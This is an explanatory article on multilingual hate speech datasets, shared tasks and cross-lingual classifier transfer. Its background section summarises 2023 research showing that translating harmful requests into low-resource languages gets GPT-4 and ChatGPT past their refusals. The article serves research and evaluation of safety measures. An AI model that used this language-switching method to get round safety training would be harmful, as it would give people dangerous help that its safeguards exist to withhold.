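# Multilingual hate speech detection and content moderation research before the 2023 language model jailbreaks

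## Background: detecting abuse and refusing harmful requests

Hate speech detection is the branch of natural language processing (NLP, the computer processing of human language) that builds software to find hateful posts. Online platforms use this software in content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove, hide or leave up. Companies that build chatbots face a related problem, since they want the chatbot to refuse requests for help with crime, self-harm or harassment. Hate speech detection and chatbot refusals have both tended to work best in English. Researchers on hate speech and moderation had documented this weakness for years before three papers reported it in chatbots in October 2023.

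Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried 520 harmful requests on OpenAI's GPT-4 in four languages with little digital text. GPT-4 engaged with 79% of the requests in at least one of those languages, compared with under 1% in English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, and Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, found that ChatGPT and other models gave harmful answers more often in other languages than in English.

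Comparing these results with the older ones takes some care, because researchers in the two fields measure different things and sometimes use the same word for different sets of languages.

### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Laws and platform rules differ on which groups they protect, but they usually cover race, religion, nationality, sex, sexual orientation and disability. Offensive language includes insults and obscenities, and toxicity is a broad label for rude, abusive or profane text. Both terms apply regardless of the target, and in practice they overlap a lot.

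Calling a football referee a blind idiot online is offensive and toxic, but it is not hate speech. A post arguing that people of a certain faith should not be allowed to live near schools is hate speech, even if it contains no rude words. Software that reacts mainly to rude words will flag the insult and miss the post about faith. It will also tend to flag people who use a slur in a friendly way within the group it targets.

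The choice of label affects any comparison between languages. If the English training data mark hate speech and the Italian test data mark anything offensive, a model will do badly in Italian mainly because the two datasets label different things.

### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, such as hateful or not hateful. To build one, researchers collect posts, have paid workers or volunteers label them, and keep some out of training as a test set. The model estimates the probability that each remaining post is hateful. A training procedure repeatedly compares these estimates with the human labels and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. The researchers then choose a cut-off probability for classifying a post as hateful, often 0.5, and run the model on the test set.

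Accuracy, the share of test posts that a model labels correctly, is misleading when hateful posts are rare, as they are on most platforms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful. A classifier that labels every post "not hateful" is useless to a moderator, but it is right 950 times, an accuracy of 95%. A second classifier that finds 30 of the 50 hateful posts and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones is useful, but it makes 60 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 94%.

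Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each category, the F1 score combines precision (of the posts the model put in the category, how many belong there) with recall (of the posts that belong there, how many the model found):

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

For the hateful category, the second classifier has 30 correct, 40 false alarms and 20 misses, so its F1 is 60/120, or 0.50. For the other category, it has 910 correct, 20 false alarms and 40 misses, so its F1 is 1,820/1,880, or 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so the rare category counts as much as the common one.

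| | Calls everything "not hateful" | Finds 30 of 50, with 40 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| F1, hateful | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1, not hateful | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of posts in the test set. If the second classifier still catches 60% of hateful posts and flags about 4% of harmless ones, but half the posts in the test set are hateful, its F1 on the hateful category rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and its macro-F1 from 0.73 to 0.77. Datasets in different languages often have very different proportions of hateful posts, so a gap of a few points between two languages may be due to the data alone.

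A single score also doesn't show which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. To find out, researchers use functional tests, which are sets of short hand-written cases. Each set checks one ability, such as telling a hateful sentence from a sentence that quotes it to condemn it.

### How labels in one language can serve another

Labelling is slow and expensive, and most languages have few labelled posts or none. Since about 2019, the main technical response has been the multilingual encoder, a model such as mBERT or XLM-R that is first trained on ordinary text in about 100 languages and then adapted to classification. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict words hidden from sentences. This requires a lot of text but no labels. mBERT was pretrained on Wikipedia.

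A multilingual encoder uses one set of weights and one vocabulary of word fragments for all its languages. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even across languages. Researchers add a small classifying layer on top and train it on labelled English posts. If a hateful Spanish post gets numbers close to those of hateful English posts, the layer will classify it correctly without any labelled Spanish examples. Training a classifier on labelled text in one language and using it in another with no labelled examples in that language is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

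Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, saw promise in multilingual pretraining because it requires labels in only a few languages instead of every language. They also noted that the encoder cannot learn a language that has almost no digital text, so pretraining widens the gap between that language and languages with more text.

A language's grammatical structure matters as well as the amount of data available in it. Of 1,139 categories in a database of grammatical features, Joshi and colleagues found 549 that occur in languages with few resources and in none of those with more, so models get little exposure to them. They cite published results for an encoder that matched English sentences with their translations, a much simpler task than recognising an insult. It failed on 7.8% of sentences in Arabic and 60.7% in Amharic, a related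 language with far fewer resources.

Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one text, also makes detection harder, because a post that switches between Hindi and English may not resemble much of the encoder's training text in either language.

### Safety training and refusal

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word, and at that stage it will continue a harmful text as readily as a recipe. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) outlines how OpenAI turned such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the model on examples of good answers that people had written. People also ranked alternative answers by quality, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then made the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

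Safety training uses methods of this kind to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by giving refusals the high score. Developers usually add red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards before release, and filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. These filters are often classifiers, so the older research on abuse detection applies to them fairly directly.

Safety training closely resembles zero-shot transfer. The model picks up many languages in pretraining, then learns to refuse mostly from English examples, and its developers have to hope that the refusals carry over to other languages. Deng and colleagues describe the failure of refusals to carry over in these terms. Both they and Yong and colleagues call it "mismatched generalization", a term from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt for when a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. For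 GPT-4, this explanation remains an inference. Yong and colleagues say they show how the attack gets through but not why, because the model's training is proprietary.

Refusing a request is only partly comparable to classifying a post, because most of what a chatbot has to refuse is not hate speech. "Tell me how to rob a bank", an example from Wang and colleagues, contains no abuse, so even a perfect hate speech classifier would not flag it. Insults and social bias are two of the 14 safety issues in their test set; the rest include crime, physical harm and privacy.

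A classifier outputs one of a few labels, whereas a chatbot produces text that somebody must then judge. Yong and colleagues sorted GPT-4's answers into those that engaged with the request, those that refused it, and those that were "unclear". The unclear answers were nonsense, translations of the request into English, or misunderstandings, such as taking a hacking "script" for a theatre script. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model said it did not understand the language. Deng and colleagues labelled answers "unsafe", "safe" or "invalid", while Wang and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no judgement of whether each answer was safe.

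A classifier that works poorly in Zulu is worse at detecting abuse in that language. A chatbot with the same weakness may fail to detect the harm in a request, but it may also be unable to write a useful answer. The danger is greatest when a chatbot is proficient enough in a language to help with a harmful request, but its refusals have not carried over to that language.

Refusal and detection are also scored differently. The unsafe rate is the share of a model's answers judged harmful, so it doesn't count refusals of harmless requests. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero, whereas a classifier that flagged everything would score poorly on macro-F1. Deng and colleagues therefore needed separate tests to measure how much general ability a model lost through extra safety training.

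A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it is meant to refuse. The closest equivalent in moderation is misspelling a slur so that the classifier misses it, although the poster wants existing text to be mislabeled, while a jailbreaker wants the model to write something new. A person can also get a harmful answer by accident, just by asking in their own language, and Deng and colleagues tested that case separately from deliberate attacks.

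### Two ways to rank languages by resources

Here, a low-resource language means one with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it, though the field has never agreed on a definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found that some used the term to mean a shortage of labelled data, while others meant few speakers, missing software, or no place in schools and government. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted 1,073 languages that NLP papers had described as low-resource or similar in a title or abstract. These languages have anywhere from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers each.

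Two of the October papers sorted languages into tiers, with different schemes. Yong and colleagues used the six classes of Joshi and colleagues, who had grouped about 2,500 languages by how many labelled datasets each had in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it had, as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Position | Examples | Tier in Yong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
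| 0 | Left-Behinds | virtually no text | Dahalo, Warlpiri | low |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labels | Cherokee, Fijian | low |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a few labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | low |
| 3 | Rising Stars | much text, few labels | Indonesian, Hebrew | mid |
| 4 | Underdogs | much text, fewer labels than class 5 | Russian, Korean | high |
| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Spanish | high |

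Class 0 alone holds 2,191 languages, and class 5 holds seven.

Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. Languages above 1% were high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% were medium-resource, and those below 0.1% were low-resource. They took the method from Lai and colleagues, who had a fourth tier below 0.01%. The shares are based on software that detects each page's main language, so a page that mixes two languages counts towards only one of them.

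Seven languages appear in both papers' lists, and three of them are one tier lower in the second scheme than in the first. The shares come from Lai and colleagues (2023).

| Language | Tier by Joshi class | Share of Common Crawl | Tier by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | high | 4.87% | high |
| Italian | high | 2.57% | high |
| Arabic | high | 0.67% | medium |
| Hindi | high | 0.16% | medium |
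| Thai | mid | 0.41% | medium |
| Ukrainian | mid | 0.33% | medium |
| Bengali | mid | 0.093% | low |

Bengali is thus mid-resource in one paper and low-resource in the other, where it narrowly misses the 0.1% line. It has about 272 million speakers, more than Russian, but its share of the archive is one twenty-second of Dutch's. The 2020 paper puts it in Joshi class 3, while slides on the same taxonomy from ACM IKDD, a data science association, list it in class 4, which would make it high-resource.

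The two papers have no low-resource language in common. Yong and colleagues used the term for Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, while Deng and colleagues used it for ten languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and Swahili. Wang and colleagues used neither scheme. They chose ten of the world's most widely used languages and called some of them, including Japanese, low-resource relative to the models' training text, although Japanese is in class 5 and makes up almost 5% of Common Crawl. None of these measures counts labelled hate speech or safety training examples, which are the most directly relevant resources.

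A paper's results can depend on where it divides medium-resource from low-resource languages. In their test of plain requests, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT had a higher unsafe rate in low-resource languages than in medium-resource ones. If they had counted Bengali as medium-resource, ChatGPT's rate would have been lower in the low-resource languages, though GPT-4's would still have been higher.

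## Labelled datasets and shared tasks

Some of the best-known datasets of labelled abuse in languages other than English came from shared tasks. A shared task is an open competition in which organisers label a set of posts, other researchers build classifiers for them, and the organisers score the results.

GermEval 2018, a competition for German, followed the usual steps of a shared task. In *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer describe how they collected and labelled 8,541 tweets. They gave participants 5,009 labelled tweets for training and used the other 3,532 as the test set. Each of the twenty teams could submit up to three sets of predictions per task for the test tweets. The organisers ranked these by macro-F1, and the teams wrote papers explaining their systems.

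The organisers also put each user's tweets entirely in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well by recognising the writing style of a few people who often post abuse.

In the main GermEval task, classifiers had to separate offensive tweets from all others. A second task split the offensive tweets into profanity (swearing at nobody in particular), insult and abuse. Abuse, which made up 22% of the test tweets, mostly meant degrading someone as a member of a group, so it is the category closest to hate speech. The only earlier public German dataset that Wiegand and colleagues knew of had about 500 tweets.

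### Competitions from 2018 to 2020

Several other languages got their first competitions at about the same time. At EVALITA 2018, an Italian evaluation campaign, nine teams entered a task on hate speech in Italian, and 16 entered one on misogyny in Italian and English. A sister competition covered misogyny in Spanish and English. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (Jiang and Zubiaga, 2024) lists 24 competitions between 2018 and 2023.

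Researchers also began studying Hindi-English code-mixing early. In the 2018 TRAC competition, 30 teams tried to detect aggression in about 39,000 Facebook and Twitter texts. Two smaller code-mixed datasets from that year had 4,575 and 3,679 tweets. Code-mixed text often needs transliteration, an extra processing step that converts words from one script to another by sound.

HASOC, a yearly competition on hate speech and offensive content, began in 2019 with 17,657 posts in English, German and Hindi. Its labels recorded whether a post was hateful or offensive, what kind of offence it contained, and whether it had a target. Thirty-seven teams entered. The organisers added Tamil and Malayalam in 2020 and Marathi in 2021.

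HatEval 2019 (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 5*) covered only hate speech against immigrants and women, in 13,000 English and 6,600 Spanish tweets. Annotators also marked whether each hateful tweet attacked an individual or a group, and whether it was aggressive. Because the two languages shared one annotation scheme, the dataset later became useful for cross-lingual transfer experiments.

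The English results were poor. The best of 69 submissions scored a macro-F1 of 0.651, the runner-up scored 0.571, and about half scored lower than a standard word-counting classifier with default settings. A large labelled dataset in a high-resource language therefore did not guarantee good detection, even with 74 teams working on the problem.

Scores were much higher at OffensEval 2020, which applied one labelling scheme to five languages (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 12*). The main task was to find offensive posts, including those that merely contained swearing.

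| Language | Training posts | Test posts | Offensive share of test set | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,089,140 | 3,897 | 28% | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.90 |
| Greek | 8,743 | 1,544 | 28% | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 31,756 | 3,528 | 20% | 0.83 |
| Danish | 2,961 | 329 | 12% | 0.81 |

The scores in the last column don't support a ranking of how well classifiers handle each language. The Turkish training set was about four times the size of the Arabic one, yet the best Turkish score was lower. The Danish test set had only 41 offensive posts, so detecting one more would have raised a good system's macro-F1 by about 0.01, the gap between first and second place.

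The English score probably overstates how well the classifiers work. Four models, trained on a smaller hand-labelled dataset, labelled the nine million training tweets and selected the test tweets. People then checked the test tweets that had been labelled offensive, but 2,500 of the 2,807 harmless test tweets kept their automatic label. Tweets that are easy for these models to label are likely to be easy for the competing classifiers too. The best English score a year earlier, on a different test set, was 0.829. Zampieri and colleagues credit the improvement to the larger training set, but the new test set may also have contributed.

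One result from OffensEval does favour multilingual encoders. The Galileo team trained XLM-R on the data for all five languages together and came first in Turkish, ahead of two teams from Turkey that used Turkish-specific resources. It finished in the top three in every other language.

The biggest competition of 2020 was the Jigsaw Multilingual Toxic Comment Classification challenge on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Jiang and Zubiaga report that 1,621 teams took part. The teams had only English training data and had to detect toxic comments in other languages, including Spanish and Turkish, so the contest was a public test of zero-shot transfer.

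### Two datasets from outside the competitions

Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis*, collected 5,647 tweets in English, 4,014 in French and 3,353 in Arabic. They wanted more than a yes-or-no label, so they asked five annotators per tweet whether the hostility was direct or indirect, what type it was, which attribute it attacked (such as gender or origin), which group it targeted, and how the tweet made them feel.

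Classifiers did well on the simplest question, whether hostility was direct or indirect, with best macro-F1 scores of 0.94 in English, 0.80 in French and 0.84 in Arabic. For type of hostility, where the choices included "offensive", "disrespectful" and "hateful", no model scored above 0.35 in any of the three languages. Annotators also agreed little, averaging 0.15 in English, 0.24 in French and 0.20 in Arabic on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When people agree so little about what "disrespectful" means, a low score is weak evidence that a classifier handles the language poorly.

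*CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) contains 4,078 pairs in English, French and Italian. Each pair consists of a hateful statement and a counter-narrative, a reply that challenges it with facts or argument. Staff of non-governmental organisations wrote the replies. The dataset is mainly meant to help software draft such replies, so it is less relevant to classification than the others. However, it is an early example of multilingual work on what a system should write in response to hate, which is closer to a chatbot's job than flagging posts is.

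### Counting datasets by language

Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) searched three literature databases for papers up to March 2022 and found 492 datasets on hateful communication in 49 languages. Their count, published in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, is the fullest and includes datasets on cyberbullying and toxicity.

| Language | Datasets |
|---|---|
| English | 298 |
| Arabic | 37 |
| Spanish | 29 |
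| Russian | 25 |
| Bengali | 22 |
| French | 22 |
| German | 20 |
| Hindi-English, code-mixed | 17 |
| Urdu | 11 |
| Kazakh | 2 |
| Malay | 1 |

Before 2017, almost every dataset was in English. From about 2018, the languages outside the five most common had almost as many new datasets each year as English did.

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, measured the same shift with a stricter count, including only documented, obtainable hate speech datasets in eight widely spoken languages. Of the 75 that qualified, 29 were in English, 12 in Arabic and three in Indonesian. English's share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Yu and colleagues' figure for English is 61%, but the two percentages are compatible because the reviews used different definitions and sets of languages.

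Some widely spoken languages had very few labelled datasets. Yu and colleagues counted one for Malay. Indonesian, the national language of more than 270 million people, had three usable hate speech datasets, and Tonneau and colleagues could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets they found. Jiang and Zubiaga catalogued the data behind 67 papers on cross-lingual detection and listed two Chinese datasets, both from 2022.

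Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource, but it had more abuse datasets than German. Researchers in Bangladesh produced most of them. Yu and colleagues found that abuse data in most languages other than English likewise come mainly from countries where the language is official. A language's supply of abuse data therefore depends on whether it has an active local research community as well as on how much text it has online. By the time of the chatbot tests, there was a fair amount of Bengali data for training a classifier, though chatbot developers may not have used it.

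These counts also include datasets that researchers could not get. Only 251 of the 492 datasets were public or available on request, and 21 of those had wrong or dead links.

### Why scores from different datasets are hard to compare

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hate speech or offensive language (Mnassri, 2024, *A survey on multi-lingual offensive language detection*). Only 28% of the datasets in Yu and colleagues' review were designed to capture hate speech specifically. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) cites posts that one study labelled as hate speech and another as abusive language. OffensEval mostly covers language other than hate speech, since only 190 of the 850 English test tweets that insulted or threatened a target were aimed at a group.

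Definitions also vary by language. Yu and colleagues found that French and Spanish definitions stress gender, while Arabic ones stress race and religion. When a classifier trained on Spanish data is tested on Arabic data, the subject therefore changes as well as the language.

Sampling is also difficult because hateful posts are rare, and a random sample of a few thousand tweets would contain very few. Most organisers therefore search for them deliberately. For HatEval, Basile and colleagues monitored the accounts of likely victims and known haters, and searched for keywords such as "refugee", "#buildthatwall" and "bitch" in English, and "sudaca", a slur for South Americans, in Spanish. Even then, only about 10% of the tweets they labelled were hateful, and they raised the proportion to about 42% in the released data.

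Wiegand and colleagues first searched for tweets containing insults such as "Idiot" or "Schmarotzer" (freeloader). The results contained hardly any other insults, so a classifier would have learned a very short list of words. They sampled from the timelines of about 100 users instead, but there the word "Flüchtlinge" (refugees) and the names of the politicians Merkel and Maas appeared almost only in offensive tweets. A classifier could have scored well by treating any negative tweet about refugees as offensive, so the organisers added more tweets that mentioned these terms.

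In OffensEval 2020 the labelling scheme was the same for all five languages, but the sampling was not:

- The Arabic team kept only tweets with at least two uses of "ya", a word for addressing someone directly, because it is common in insults.
- The Danish team took comments from Facebook, Reddit and a tabloid newspaper, and used a list of abusive terms to find some of them.
- The Greek team searched for television hashtags, insulting terms and the phrase "you are".
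- The Turkish team filtered only for common Turkish words, so its data come closest to ordinary Twitter traffic.

These choices may explain part of the gap between Arabic and Turkish, since an insult addressed to someone is presumably easier to spot than the varied offensive language in an unfiltered stream.

Datasets built with matching keywords in each language can still be hard to compare. Ousidhoum and colleagues began with 15 roughly equivalent phrases in English, French and Arabic and got different kinds of tweets from each. They revised the search terms three times, adding topics that provoked abuse in each language, such as illegal immigrants in English, "Islamo-gauchisme" (Islamic leftism) in French and Iran in Arabic. In the final data, 514 English tweets attacked people for their sexual orientation, compared with 12 in French and none in Arabic. The gap surely reflects the search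 terms and label wording more than how common homophobia is in each language.

They also removed most tweets that mixed languages, to avoid confusing the annotators. This was reasonable for a clean dataset, but it excluded the kind of text that many bilingual people write.

### A word that changes with place

Annotators' own culture affects how they label text. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation of "Pakistani" in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom.

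Suppose a cricket fan in Lahore tweets "Well played, our Paki boys", and a researcher searching for slurs collects the tweet. An annotator in Karachi would mark it as harmless, but one in Leeds, seeing only the text, might well mark it as hateful. A classifier trained only on British annotators' labels will learn that the word signals hate and will flag fans in Pakistan, while one trained only on Pakistani annotators' labels will learn that it is harmless and will miss racist abuse in Britain. Either classifier could get an excellent macro-F1, because the same annotators would have labelled the test set.

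Ideally, annotators come from the same place as the posts they label, or researchers at least record where both are from. Tonneau and colleagues found that none of the English datasets they surveyed recorded both origins. About two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets did, and in those the origins matched at least partly. In one well-known collection of English tweets, 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the posts were from Venezuela.

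HatEval has a milder version of this mismatch between annotators and data. Its expert annotators spoke British English and Castilian Spanish, but "#buildthatwall" is an American slogan, and one of the paper's examples of a hateful Spanish tweet attacks an Argentinian politician.

Counting datasets by language hides gaps between countries that share a language. Most of the tweets in the English datasets came from people in the United States and Britain, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented relative to their numbers of English speakers. Tonneau and colleagues could determine the writer's location for only 8% of the English posts, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the skew is large. Someone in Lagos who writes in English may therefore get poor protection, even though English is the best-resourced language in the field. The Fulani, for example, are an ethnic group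 and one of the main targets of online hate in Nigeria, but the American and British posts used to train a classifier would rarely mention them.

### What a good score means

Shared tasks allow a fair comparison of methods because every team gets the same training data and the same test. They can also show that decent detection is possible in a language with a few thousand labelled posts. The Arabic result at OffensEval is good evidence of this, at least for tweets similar to those in the training set.

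A classifier's score on a shared task's test set is weak evidence of how it would perform on a live platform, mainly because the proportion of hateful posts is so different. For example, suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. On a test set like HatEval's, where 42% of the tweets are hateful, about 74% of the posts it flags are hateful. For the same classifier, the figure drops to 31% if 10% of posts are hateful, and to about 4% if 1% are. In that last case, a moderator would have to read about 25 flagged posts to find a hateful one.

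Live traffic also contains much that organisers remove from their datasets. GermEval, for example, excluded retweets, very short tweets and tweets with links. New topics and slurs appear after the training data are complete, and a competition that draws its training and test posts from the same few months does not measure how quickly a classifier goes out of date. Functional tests such as Multilingual HateCheck can expose some weaknesses that a sampled test set misses, but they don't measure live performance either.

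Shared tasks could not establish how much worse detection is outside English, because each language had its own posts, annotators and proportion of offensive content. Differences in scores reflect all of these as well as the effect of language. HatEval's best English score was well below OffensEval's best Danish score, but this does not show that classifiers work better in Danish. The dataset counts are firmer evidence of unequal protection because they show directly where developers had little or no training data.

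### Datasets since 2023

The supply of data has kept growing, most notably for African languages. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) provides datasets in 15 of them. The posts come from X, formerly Twitter, and each is labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral, according to *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), a paper on adapting language models to African social media. Having separate labels for hateful and abusive posts avoids the OffensEval problem of mixing group hatred with swearing. The AfriHate team, which included Ousidhoum, involved local communities in deciding what counts as hate speech.

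*An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis* (Zaghouani and Biswas, 2025) adds to the Arabic datasets with 10,000 tweets labelled for offensive content and for the target of any hate. Annotator agreement was 0.86 on whether a tweet was offensive and 0.71 on its targets. Ousidhoum and colleagues reported a much lower figure for Arabic, but they used a longer and more subjective set of questions, so the two results are not directly comparable. The new dataset suggests that annotators can agree fairly well when the questions are simple.

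Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, still count the shortage of data in low-resource languages among the main obstacles, along with code-mixing and hate that depends on local culture. They suggest that translating posts into English can help with detection but may remove the social context that makes a post hateful. Labels also remain inconsistent across datasets, so anyone training one classifier on HatEval, AfriHate and Ousidhoum and colleagues' tweet dataset first has to decide which labels mean the same thing.

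## Experiments on transfer between languages

Transfer experiments allow a fairer comparison between languages than shared tasks do. Researchers train one classifier on labelled posts in language A and another on labelled posts in language B, then run both on the same test posts in B (zero-shot for the first classifier). Because the texts, labels and proportion of hate are the same in both tests, any gap between the scores comes from the training.

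Language explains only part of that gap, because the two training sets may also differ in size, topic and what the annotators counted as hateful. In an example from Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022), annotators of one English dataset marked as hateful a forum post arguing that Mexicans have plenty of space in their own countries, while annotators of a German dataset did not mark "We don't want any Russians here!" as hateful. The classifier trained in language B usually avoids such mismatches because its training and test posts tend to come from the same collection.

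### Early results

In *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection utilising frozen Transformer Language Models*, Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020) used the English and Spanish tweets from HatEval, which has the same definition of hate speech for both languages. They froze the weights of a multilingual encoder and trained only a small classifying block on top. Their scores are F1 for the hateful category alone, so they are not comparable with macro-F1.

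On the Spanish test set, the classifier trained on Spanish scored 0.697, and the one using only English training data (zero-shot transfer) scored 0.534. About 41% of the test tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would score 0.584, higher than the zero-shot score.

Stappen and colleagues base their optimism on experiments that mixed some Spanish tweets into the English training data. The score rose from 0.581 with 1% of the Spanish training set to 0.624 with 10% and 0.672 with 25%. The English tweets helped, since 10% of the Spanish data on its own gave only 0.587. When the researchers machine-translated the Spanish test tweets into English, the English-trained classifier scored 0.644. The classifier had evidently learned something useful from English, but the encoder did not represent Spanish and English tweets similarly enough for it to carry over to untranslated Spanish.

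Aluru, Mathew and colleagues covered more languages in *Deep Learning Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2020), with 16 datasets in nine languages. They trained on eight languages at a time and tested on the ninth, using two multilingual encoders, mBERT and LASER. The table gives the better zero-shot macro-F1 for seven of the languages, next to the best score from training on all the data in the test language.

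| Test language | Trained on the other eight | Trained on the test language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.037 |
| French | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.111 |
| Polish | 0.591 | 0.716 | 0.125 |
| Italian | 0.686 | 0.826 | 0.140 |
| Indonesian | 0.626 | 0.812 | 0.186 |
| Spanish | 0.541 | 0.733 | 0.192 |
| German | 0.544 | 0.766 | 0.222 |

Portuguese is the most encouraging case. Zero-shot transfer scored close to a classifier trained on the full Portuguese training set and beat one trained on 256 Portuguese posts. Transfer to Italian also scored well, at 0.686, but a classifier trained on just 64 Italian posts matched it, even though the transfer used more than 100,000 labelled posts in eight other languages.

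The zero-shot column also somewhat overstates how well transfer would work in practice. It reports the score of the better encoder for each language, but a developer with no labelled Polish posts would have had no way to tell that LASER scored 0.591 on Polish and mBERT only 0.073. Aluru and colleagues also tuned their models on labelled validation posts in the test language, which would not be available in a true zero-shot setting.

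In *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Content Filtering*, Pelicon, Shekhar and colleagues (2021) were similarly optimistic about classifiers trained only on English, though they too found a performance gap between these and classifiers trained on the test language.

### Hate against immigrants and hate against women

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, suspected that pooling different kinds of hate concealed a failure. Stappen and colleagues had treated HatEval's two targets, immigrants and women, as one category. Nozza separated them, added Italian data from the two EVALITA 2018 competitions, and trained mBERT on each language and target. These are the macro-F1 scores:

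| Target | Trained on | Tested on Italian | Tested on Spanish | Tested on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Italian | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.635 |
| Immigrants | Spanish | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.596 |
| Immigrants | English | 0.590 | 0.633 | 0.368 |
| Women | Italian | 0.808 | 0.463 | 0.545 |
| Women | Spanish | 0.337 | 0.839 | 0.558 |
| Women | English | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.559 |

For hate against immigrants, transfer seemed to work. On Spanish tweets, English training scored 0.633 and Spanish training 0.630, and Italian training beat both.

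The figure of 0.368 for training and testing on English is surprisingly low. Nozza traced it to hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which the organisers had used to collect tweets and which the classifier learned to treat as a sign of hate. Stappen and colleagues had already noticed the underlying problem in HatEval's English data. Tweets mentioning "build the wall" or "build that wall" were hateful 97% of the time in the training and validation sets but only 35% of the time in the test set. The Italian and Spanish training data didn't link these phrases to hate as strongly, so classifiers trained on either language did better on English than the English classifier did.

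Classifiers for hate against women scored much lower in Italian and Spanish when they were trained on another language. On Italian tweets, the classifier trained on English scored 0.449, compared with 0.808 for the one trained on Italian. The classifier trained on Spanish scored only 0.337, although Spanish and Italian are closely related. On English tweets, all three classifiers scored about the same.

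Testing on both targets together gave a middling score of 0.513 for transfer from English and Spanish into Italian, but this combined score does not show the difference between the two targets.

### Swear words taken literally

Nozza attributes the collapse to a particular way of swearing. When Italians drop something, they may say *porca puttana*. The words mean "pig" and "whore", but the phrase is an exclamation like "damn it" and expresses no particular hostility to women. *Porca troia* works in the same way, and Spanish speakers use *puta* as both an exclamation and an insult.

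English has no close equivalent of the Italian phrase *porca puttana*, and an English training set contains words for "whore" mainly as insults. A multilingual encoder gives *puttana* a vector similar to those of its English translations, and the classifying layer has learned that such vectors usually indicate misogyny. The English data contains no examples showing that *porca* in front of the word changes the meaning, so the classifier flags the tweet.

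One of Nozza's examples is an Italian tweet asking how on earth anyone can break a washing machine. A classifier trained on English and Spanish labelled it misogynous. Nozza estimated how much each word or phrase influenced the classifiers' decisions, and found that *porca puttana* pushed this classifier towards "misogynous" but pushed one trained on Italian towards "not misogynous".

Nozza then counted how often each classifier was right about test tweets containing these expressions.

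| Test language | Tweets with such expressions | Transferred classifier correct | Classifier trained in the language correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 294 | 9 (3%) | 291 (99%) |
| Spanish | 627 | 365 (58%) | 514 (82%) |

*Porca puttana* alone appeared in 276 Italian tweets. Annotators had marked every one as not misogynous, and the transferred classifier got every one wrong.

These errors are false alarms, in which the classifier flagged people who were swearing about household appliances. It did not let abuse of women through. A platform that relied on it would remove harmless Italian posts and overwhelm its moderators with others. The chatbots of October 2023 made the opposite error by answering requests they should have refused.

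The expressions account for much of the collapse. When Nozza removed them from the data, the English-to-Italian score rose from 0.449 to 0.662, and the Spanish-to-Italian score from 0.337 to 0.627. A larger encoder, XLM-R, also did better from English to Italian, scoring 0.604, but this was still 0.2 below the version trained on Italian.

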